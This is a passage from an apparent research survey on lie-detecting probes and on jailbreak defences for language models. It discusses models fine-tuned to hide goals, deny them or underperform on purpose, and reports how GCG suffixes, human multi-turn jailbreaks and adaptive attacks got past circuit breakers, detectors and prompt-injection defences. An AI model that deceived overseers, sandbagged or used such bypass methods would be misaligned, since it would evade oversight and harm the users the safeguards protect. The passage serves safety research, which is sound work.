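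Removing a direction can also mislead, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, looked for deception directions by repeatedly finding one, removing it and searching what was left. They found about 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. A model may not use all of these, but if it uses even a few, removing one might change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the direction was irrelevant.

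Recovery is the most demanding test because the researcher has to remove the concept completely before restoring it. Zou and colleagues relied mainly on correlation and manipulation.

### The utility experiment

They show most clearly that these tests can disagree by comparing five ways to find a direction in Llama-2-Chat-13B for utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is. The scenarios came in pairs, one better than the other.

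The researchers tested correlation by checking how often each direction picked out the better scenario in new pairs. To test manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model generate the next 40 tokens twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether the first continuation was more positive. To test termination, they projected the direction out and measured the drop in accuracy. They didn't run a recovery test.

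Logistic regression predicted best but barely changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best overall. A direction based on the difference between two prompts did well at prediction and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. Principal component analysis and a clustering method did well on all three tests (prediction, manipulation and removal).

A direction that predicts a concept well can be a poor direction for steering, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the concept (+1 or −1) plus random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the concept exactly, so the best classifier uses the direction (1, −1). But changing the concept changes only the first number, and the difference of means, (2, 0), matches that change. Steering along (1, −1) would also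 change the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept.

The manipulation test relied on a sentiment classifier's judgments, so a direction for cheerful language could have passed it as easily as a direction for how good a situation is.

### Warnings about the first lie detector

Zou and colleagues reported false alarms in their honesty and morality readings. They concluded that the lie detector picks up activity associated with lying as well as actual lies, and that the immorality indicator may not reliably track the model's intent, "if one exists".

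It can even be hard to tell whether an alarm is false. In the scenario about the destroyed gradebook, the model's answer gave the grade as a D−, which looks honest. But the model's probabilities for the grade token were 39.8% for D, 37.3% for C, 11.6% for B and 11.3% for A. The software picked the most likely token. Random sampling from these probabilities would have produced a better grade than D about 60% of the time. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of potential dishonesty behind an honest answer. If they are right, checking the detector only against the final text would count a correct warning as a mistake.

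### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering on a much larger scale, using 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote passages that included each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Most methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included deliberately difficult passages that used a related word in a different sense.

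They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

To test steering, the researchers pushed the model towards the concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gave 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, choosing the best on half of the instructions and testing it on the other half.

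These are some of the average results:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
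| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

As in the utility experiment, the linear probe detects the concept almost perfectly but provides almost no useful steering. Difference of means steers better, but still far worse than prompting the model to mention the concept.

A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, detected concepts nearly as well as the best internal readings. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to interpret a model's internal representations, because it shows that a direction that tracks vocabulary could still get a high detection score. However, many of the 500 concepts were close to particular words or phrases, so the result doesn't show that readings of honesty work the same way.

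LAT performed poorly partly because of how Wu and colleagues used it. They took activations from every token of ordinary passages and paired them at random, whereas Zou and colleagues had used a template asking about the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark also underestimated sparse autoencoders because their features were poorly labelled. They relabelled features in Gemma-2-9B by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts with particular tags, such as "baseball". With the new labels, steering performed almost as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting. They kept only features that matched a tag well and seemed likely to affect the output, so the result shows that some features steer well, but it doesn't show that a researcher can find one for any given concept.

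They also point out that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This is a good defence of steering as a research tool, but the reason prompting works better matters little to someone who just wants to change a model's behaviour.

### How steering varies

The averages in AxBench hide large differences. For difference of means, the steering score in Gemma-2-9B was 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction, so a researcher can't make up for a weak direction just by increasing the steering strength.

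The effects of steering also vary between concepts, as Zeng, Emami and Choi found with personality traits. The best steering vector can depend on the input, which is probably why computing a vector for each question worked much better than using one fixed vector in the 2023 honesty experiments.

Bartoszcze and colleagues doubt that any single method will work everywhere, because some concepts may not correspond to directions. They also warn that two steering vectors used together may strengthen each other or cancel out. Success on a few prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a steering vector will behave in general use.

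### Deception probes and their false alarms

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built a deception probe for Llama-3.3-70B using instructions from the 2023 honesty work. They gave the model the same factual statements under an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two conditions apart. They cut each statement off partway through, as in "The blue whale is the", so that the probe couldn't learn from whether the statement was true.

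The probe did surprisingly well in more realistic tests, such as one in which a model playing a trader hid its use of inside information. The headline result was that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while raising a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code had set the alarm threshold using individual tokens rather than whole replies. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

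The probe also flagged completely honest replies. To find out why, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

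A probe with the default instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies, but its scores on individual sets ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX.

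Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each set raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. A single probe chosen beforehand on separate examples averaged 0.721. Probes trained directly on examples from each set did almost perfectly on nine of the ten. The activations for honest and deceptive replies are therefore easy to separate within most sets, but it is hard to find a difference that carries over to new situations.

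Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive, because changing the instructions affects the probes' readings much more than changing the facts does. But the instructions would have just as large an effect if the probes were detecting the instruction itself. The Boeing example fits that explanation better, because the model was instructed to mislead but gave a true answer.

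### Belief, or something that goes with it?

The main objection to readings of honesty and similar concepts is that a direction may track the wording, topic or instructions that usually accompany a belief or intention in researchers' examples, rather than the belief or intention itself. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that better probes alone won't solve the problem, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive.

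One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, its behavior may be closer to the opossum's reflex than to the poker player's bluff.

Role-play can also make a benchmark's dishonesty labels unreliable. In one test, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing a story. The benchmark would label the denial dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

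A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief, its claim to be Qwen was sincere, and a lie detector shouldn't flag it.

The best reply is to set intent aside and look for statements that the model represents as false, in cases where the text doesn't reveal this. Cooney and colleagues tried this with 13 models they had fine-tuned to hide something. One model treated every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

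Existing detectors did badly. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 when prompts told models to lie to 0.52 on the fine-tuned models, where guessing would score 0.5. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they retained some ability to rank lies above honest answers, but the thresholds for flagging lies no longer worked.

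Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, about half of which contained a false statement that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Some of the probes combined information from many tokens and layers. The researchers then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues.

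In the most telling comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal in the same words, but only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Wording and topic can't explain this result because they were the same for both models. The probe might have detected some other trace of the goal left by fine-tuning. But it had been trained on ordinary contradictions, so it is striking that it scored the false denials as falsehoods.

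The results varied more across all eight models. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not have believed that it had the goal when asked. They point out that AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This explanation may well be right, but if a probe's failure can count as evidence that the belief was absent, the test is circular unless the belief can be established independently.

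A much simpler method detected lies about as well as the probe in these models. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

### What a reading licenses

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that it could support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has this goal". They consider the strong hope well out of reach. Later results from Hollinsworth and colleagues bring detectors closer to it, but one of their experiments shows why a reading with no sign of lying still can't rule out a hidden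 goal.

Researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials while flagging 2% of honest answers. With free users, the model also denied having the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials, the same rate as for honest answers. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would therefore not have detected the goal. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may not "believe" that it has the goal.

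Positive readings also need care, especially if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, and a probe works as well as it did with the business customers. It would flag 94 of the lies but also about 1,998 honest answers, so fewer than one in 20 flagged answers would be a lie. The probe could still help choose which answers to examine, but a flag alone wouldn't justify calling an answer a lie.

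People can also change a model's activations so that a probe misses what it is meant to find. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors against models trained to evade them.

Under the suffix attack, Vicuna's activations on harmful requests still differed from those on harmless ones, and strengthening that difference restored most of the refusals. This is good evidence that the model had information about the harm and that the information could affect its behaviour. It doesn't establish that Vicuna understood the request to be wrong or decided to comply anyway.

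## Have these findings produced defences that hold?

Researchers have used findings about harmfulness, refusal and suffixes to build several kinds of defence. Most did well in their developers' own tests but much worse against other people who knew how the defences worked.

### Conditional steering

The steering test on Vicuna-13B, which restored most of the refusals that a GCG suffix had suppressed, was a simple defence as well as an experiment. The researchers compared this conditional steering with constant steering, which adds the harmfulness direction to every activation. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model refused, then the share of harmless requests that it followed:

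| | No attack | Handwritten jailbreak | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 99% / 94% | 65% / 98% | 16% / 98% |
| Constant steering | 99% / 86% | 78% / 95% | 81% / 92% |
| Conditional steering | 99% / 88% | 84% / 96% | 83% / 92% |

An invented example shows why conditional steering should do better. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 4 on the harmfulness direction. A harmful request with a suffix scores 2, and a harmless request scores −2. Constant steering with a strength of 3 adds 3 to both scores, making them 5 and 1. The model now refuses the harmful request, but the harmless one is also closer to refusal, and the gap between them is still 4. Conditional steering changes the scores to 5 and −5, a gap of 10.

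Conditional steering relies on the reading being correct. If a harmless request has a positive score, the method pushes the model towards refusing it. The reading misclassified some instructions, so steering probably caused the model to refuse some harmless requests.

In practice, the advantage over constant steering was small. With the GCG suffix, the refusal rate was two percentage points higher, a difference of about five of the 250 harmful requests. The suffix was also ready-made and had not been optimised against the steered model.

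### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a stronger intervention into the weights. Refusal training mostly affects how a reply begins, so once a jailbreak gets past the opening, little stops the model from continuing. Circuit breakers instead disrupt the activations that the model has while it is writing harmful text. If a harmful answer needs similar internal activity whichever attack produces it, the defender doesn't have to foresee the attack. (The name refers to electrical safety switches, not to the circuits of mechanistic interpretability.)

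The training uses two sets of text. The first contains harmful replies. Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so the researchers deleted the requests and kept only the replies, which gave them the activations they wanted to disrupt. The second contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, examples of correct refusals.

A frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model in training. Let $h$ be the original model's activation at a chosen layer and $h'$ the new model's. For harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

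$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\, h'(x_s))\big).$$

This loss is 1 if the new activation points the same way as the original, and 0 once the two are perpendicular. If the original activation is (3, 4), moving it to (5, 0) lowers the loss to 0.6, and moving it to (4, −3) lowers it to 0. Turning it further leaves the loss at 0. The later layers then receive an activation very different from the one they need to continue the harmful reply, and the model often produces gibberish.

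For ordinary text $x_r$, the retain loss is the distance between the old and new activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert_2.$$

This penalises any change at all. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r.$$

Training starts with only the loss for disrupting harmful activations and ends with both losses counting equally. As in LoRRA, training adjusts only a small low-rank update to the model's weights.

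The researchers tested two models on HarmBench. They also tested R2D2, a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained specifically to resist GCG. The figures are attack success rates:

| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
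| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Writing the start of the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimising input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than circuit breakers did, but PAIR succeeded against it on most requests. Circuit breakers did much better across attacks that weren't used in their training. On Llama 3, they also reduced the success rate of an attack on the refusal direction from 91.2% to 8.7%, so their protection doesn't seem to depend on that direction.

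The defence seemed to have only small side effects. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, barely changed (8.05 to 8.00), but the share of real users' ordinary requests that it refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping the reply whenever a probe flagged a token as harmful. When the probe was a small neural network, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 6.8% of the time on average across five tests, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers at about the same rate of false alarms and 32.6% for the original model. They warned that this comparison favoured the probe, because none of the attacks were designed to evade it.

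A further experiment cast some doubt on the idea of a general harmful state. Separate circuit breakers were trained on six categories of harm, and each worked best on its own category. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than training on a broad one such as illegal activities. The defence therefore works better against the kinds of harm in its training data than against other kinds.

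### How later attacks reduced the protection

The first serious challenge came a month later, when Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, strengthened the original test's attack on input embeddings and raised its success rate to 100%. This attack directly changes the vectors that enter the first layer, so it can use any point in the continuous space, including points that don't correspond to real tokens. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, note that three changes to the original test were enough and worked on both released models.

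Anyone with the model's weights can carry out this attack, but a user who can only type text can't, so Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistic for closed models. The attack also shows that the model could still produce harmful answers, even though the tests in the original paper rarely elicited them.

People then broke the defence through an ordinary chat window. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt on 240 HarmBench requests. Llama 3 with circuit breakers gave the testers harmful answers to 51.7% of the requests. At least one of six automated attacks, including GCG, succeeded on only 8.3%. Successful human attempts took 13.9 minutes on average.

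About 92% of the successful human attacks across all the defences tested took more than one turn, whereas Zou and colleagues had focused on single-turn conversations. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra turns from that of human ingenuity, and Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two success rates. But chat models normally face both multi-turn conversations and clever users.

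The same testers attacked Cygnet, a closed version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for the standard automated attacks. The human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, a higher rate than against circuit breakers alone. A defence can therefore look better than another against automated attacks but do worse against people.

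Some testers found the circuit-breaker model frustrating even for legitimate questions. One reported that certain medical words in an innocent answer could trigger the gibberish and make the conversation unusable from then on. This suggests that the training partly tied the disruption to vocabulary, much as some of the readings in the previous section responded to topic.

In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers. An automated attacker wrote the prompts in ordinary text and learned from feedback on each attempt. The original average of 3.8% accurately measured how Llama 3 handled ten particular tests, but it was a poor guide to how the model would handle a determined attacker.

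### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to behave well under attack. Doing this with GCG is extremely slow because finding each suffix takes a long search. Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations instead, so the trainer can follow the gradient directly.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. For each harmful request $x$, they had a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$ and a refusal $y$. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns the request into activations and $g$ the part that turns activations into a reply. Each round has two steps:

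1. Hold the weights fixed and find a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the harmful reply as likely as possible:

$$\delta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\ \tilde{y}\big)$$

2. Keep that change in place and adjust the weights $\theta$ to make the refusal more likely:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta^{\star}),\ y\big)$$

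The limit $\epsilon$ stops the attack from overwriting the model's activations. The researchers applied the changes at four layers, and only at the positions of the request. To protect the model's normal abilities, they mixed in ordinary conversations or penalised changes in its predictions on them.

On Llama-3-8B, the full method reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of attacks that write the start of the model's reply from 48.8% to 6.8%. Plain refusal training on the same data reduced these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so the attacks on activations account for only part of the improvement. The full method also attacked the input embeddings during training, which makes it harder to attribute the rest to the attacks on activations alone.

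The method took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, compared with more than 6,500 times for R2D2. Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Human testers again did far better than the automated attacks. Li and colleagues got harmful answers to 75.4% of requests, while the six automated attacks together succeeded on 10.0%. Training against small changes to a request's activations evidently doesn't prepare a model for everything a person can do over a long conversation.

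### Defences against the suffix itself

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to filter out improbable text. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Suppose a request has 30 tokens with that probability, followed by a 20-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 0.0001. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of 158 because the request's tokens bring down the average. A windowed filter therefore checks the prompt one stretch at a time.

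*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that these filters stop ordinary GCG. The researchers then changed the search to favour probable text as well. The new suffixes almost always passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Text that was both probable and effective was hard to find. However, the filtering blocked about one in ten ordinary prompts, which is a lot for a chat service.

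A perplexity filter has nothing to detect if an attack is readable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test of such a filter on emails containing hidden instructions for Google's Gemini models. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced normal prose. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a strict filter may block legitimate work.

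A second defence, from *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, uses the finding that GCG suffixes draw the template tokens' attention away from the request. For every prompt, it ranks the contributions that the user's tokens make to the template tokens through attention, then shrinks the top 1% to a tenth of their normal size. The defence needs no training and doesn't have to identify the suffix.

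They tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that about 60% worked beforehand:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

Attack success fell by more than half in every model, with little loss of ability. This is good evidence for the explanation of how the suffixes work, but weaker evidence that the defence holds, because the suffixes came from searches on unprotected models. A search on the protected model might find suffixes that rely less on a few very strong contributions.

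*TrapSuffix* takes a different approach and interferes with the search. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, chose a set of trap tokens and fine-tuned the model with two main losses. Let $\ell$ be the attacker's loss on a random suffix and $\ell'$ the loss after swapping in a trap token. The first training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \max(0,\ \ell' - \ell + \gamma),$$

which makes the trap suffix look better to the attacker than the random one by at least a margin $\gamma$. The second is

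$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell',$$

which falls as the attacker's loss on the trap suffix rises. The two seem to conflict, but training can satisfy both by raising the loss everywhere and raising it slightly less at the traps. If a random suffix has a loss of 10 and a trap suffix a loss of 8, the search will move towards the trap, although a loss of 8 still means that the compliant opening has a probability of only about 0.0003.

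Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01%. They also trained the model so that successful suffixes would tend to contain trap tokens, which let them trace 87.9% of attacks. They say the defence still works when the attacker knows the trap tokens.

These are the best figures for any suffix defence described here, but they apply to a narrow kind of attack. The traps mislead searches that follow a loss, so they wouldn't mislead a person who persuades a model over several turns. The traps also exist only in the fine-tuned model, so a hard test would be to search for suffixes on the original model and try them on the defended one. In image classification, researchers repeatedly found ways round defences that mislead an attacker's gradients.

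### Why defences must face adaptive attacks

Testing a defence against a fixed set of old attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. A real attacker can see that an attempt has failed, find out how the defence works and try something else. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

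A low average failure rate is also less reassuring in security than in most machine learning. Most users can put up with a translation model that fails on 1% of sentences, but if a defence fails on 1% of attacks, an attacker who finds one of them can reuse and share it.

A decade ago, defences for image classifiers also regularly passed their developers' tests and then failed against small variations on known attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it kept producing new attacks against the model as it trained, and even then only against the types of attack used in training. They argue that testing of language models had become worse than testing of image classifiers was then, because many developers just reused published jailbreaks or ran GCG without adapting it.

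### The 2025 re-evaluation

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, choosing the method that seemed most likely to work on each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

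Many of the 12 deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. The table gives the results of the automated attacks:

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for both |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
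| Training against known attacks | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training against known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training against known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for all three |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

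MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same test with the standard set of attacks. The benchmarks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences, but it is strong evidence that a low attack success rate on a fixed set is a poor measure of robustness.

The human participants beat every defence they faced. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the humans collectively succeeded every time. Hundreds of people had a chance at each task, which made a collective success more likely, but a public chat model has millions of users who could also try.

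Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that the defences can be beaten but give less indication of the resources an ordinary attacker would need. They also gave the search against the detectors each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a company could withhold. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

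### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield, a defence that reads a model's activations, shows how adaptive attacks can affect the internal signals described earlier. It scores how harmful a prompt seems and how much it resembles a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for GCG on Llama-3-8B in some settings, even with a version of GCG they had adapted to the defence.

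Derya and Sunar designed a stronger adaptive attack. It succeeded against JBShield's detector 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% of the time in the attack's best configuration. JBShield also has a component that alters the activations of flagged prompts, and the attack's success rate reached 30.7% against this full version. Recalibrating the defence with different numbers of examples didn't fix the problem.

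The attack worked by keeping the harmfulness score below its threshold. Ordinary GCG suffixes leave this score intact, but it is much less reliable against a search optimised to lower it.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. Successful suffixes produced an odd pattern across these numbers, unlike that of either harmless or plainly harmful prompts. The detector measures how unusual a pattern $f$ is by its Mahalanobis distance from the average $\mu$:

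$$D(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together. If the similarities at two layers usually rise and fall together, a prompt with a high similarity at one layer and a low similarity at the other gets a large distance, even if neither number is extreme.

The detector separated the earlier attacks from normal prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. Derya and Sunar also attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They think this is because the attack has to suppress the refusal direction to get an answer, but keep the pattern of a harmless prompt to avoid detection.

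This is more convincing than a test on old suffixes, but the same two people designed both the defence and the attack. JBShield had also reported a 0% success rate for an adapted attack. Other researchers have already defeated detectors that use the same kind of distance on raw activations.

### Where robustness stands in late 2026

None of the defences here that outsiders have seriously attacked has held for a model on its own. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training make many automated attacks fail and probably deter casual users, but neither reliably stops a skilled person with half an hour. The results for *TrapSuffix* and Representation Trajectory Verification are more promising, but they come from the researchers who built those defences.

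When developers add an outside classifier, an attacker's prompt has to get past both the classifier and the model. The 2025 results show that attacks can still succeed, even when developers combine several detectors. But the detectors in that study screened for prompt injections, and most were small models that checked the input. The results are also more than a year old. They are only indirect evidence about a large classifier that checks a current model's answers for dangerous content, especially if the company running it also limits repeated attempts.

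Open weights make a model's own defences much easier to test. Schwinn and Geisler could examine circuit breakers within weeks because they could download the models. Li and colleagues could use human testers on Cygnet, but because it was closed, they had to rely on the developers' figures for automated attacks.

The same access lets someone running a downloaded model leave out an outside classifier, since it is a separate program. The same is true of conditional steering, attention suppression and detectors such as JBShield, which all depend on extra code that runs alongside the model. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training come with the weights, but a user can undo them by fine-tuning unless the developer has found a way to make the training resist tampering.

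## Do results from open models carry over to closed ones?

Methods developed on open models carry over to closed ones better than specific results do. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now read the activations of their own closed models with tools much like those researchers built for open ones. Adversarial suffixes developed on open models worked on several closed models in 2023, but later attempts had inconsistent results, and such suffixes mostly failed in tests on models from 2025.

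### The 2023 transfer experiment

Zou and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could attack a closed model using only open ones. They made three universal suffixes with GCG, running it for 500 steps on 25 harmful requests each time. Two suffixes came from separate runs on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together. The third came from a run that added two sizes of Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. These are the attack success rates:

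| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
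| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures, in the last row, are for the ensemble rather than any single suffix. The researchers tried the three short suffixes and the joined one on each request, and counted a success if at least one of the four worked. Two suffixes that each work on 40% of requests would score 80% as an ensemble if they worked on entirely different requests, and 40% if they worked on the same ones.

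The GPT-4 column is closer to the second case. If the suffixes with rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 65% of requests. The actual ensemble reached 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix. Some requests were evidently easier than others, regardless of the suffix.

An ensemble score is a fair measure of what an attacker with several tries can do, but the PaLM-2 figures also benefit from repeated sampling. The researchers set the GPT and Claude models to give their most likely reply. For PaLM-2, they sampled eight replies and counted a success if any of them complied, so the ensemble had up to 32 chances per request.

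Joining the adversarial suffixes into one string made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long string and responded with a request for clarification.

The researchers also tracked transfer during the run on all four open models. In the first half, the loss on those models fell quickly and success on closed models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on closed models started to fall. They saw this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the later steps fitted the suffix to features specific to Vicuna and Guanaco. Since they had picked the suffix with the lowest loss from each run, they may not have picked the ones that transferred best.

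### Vicuna's link to ChatGPT

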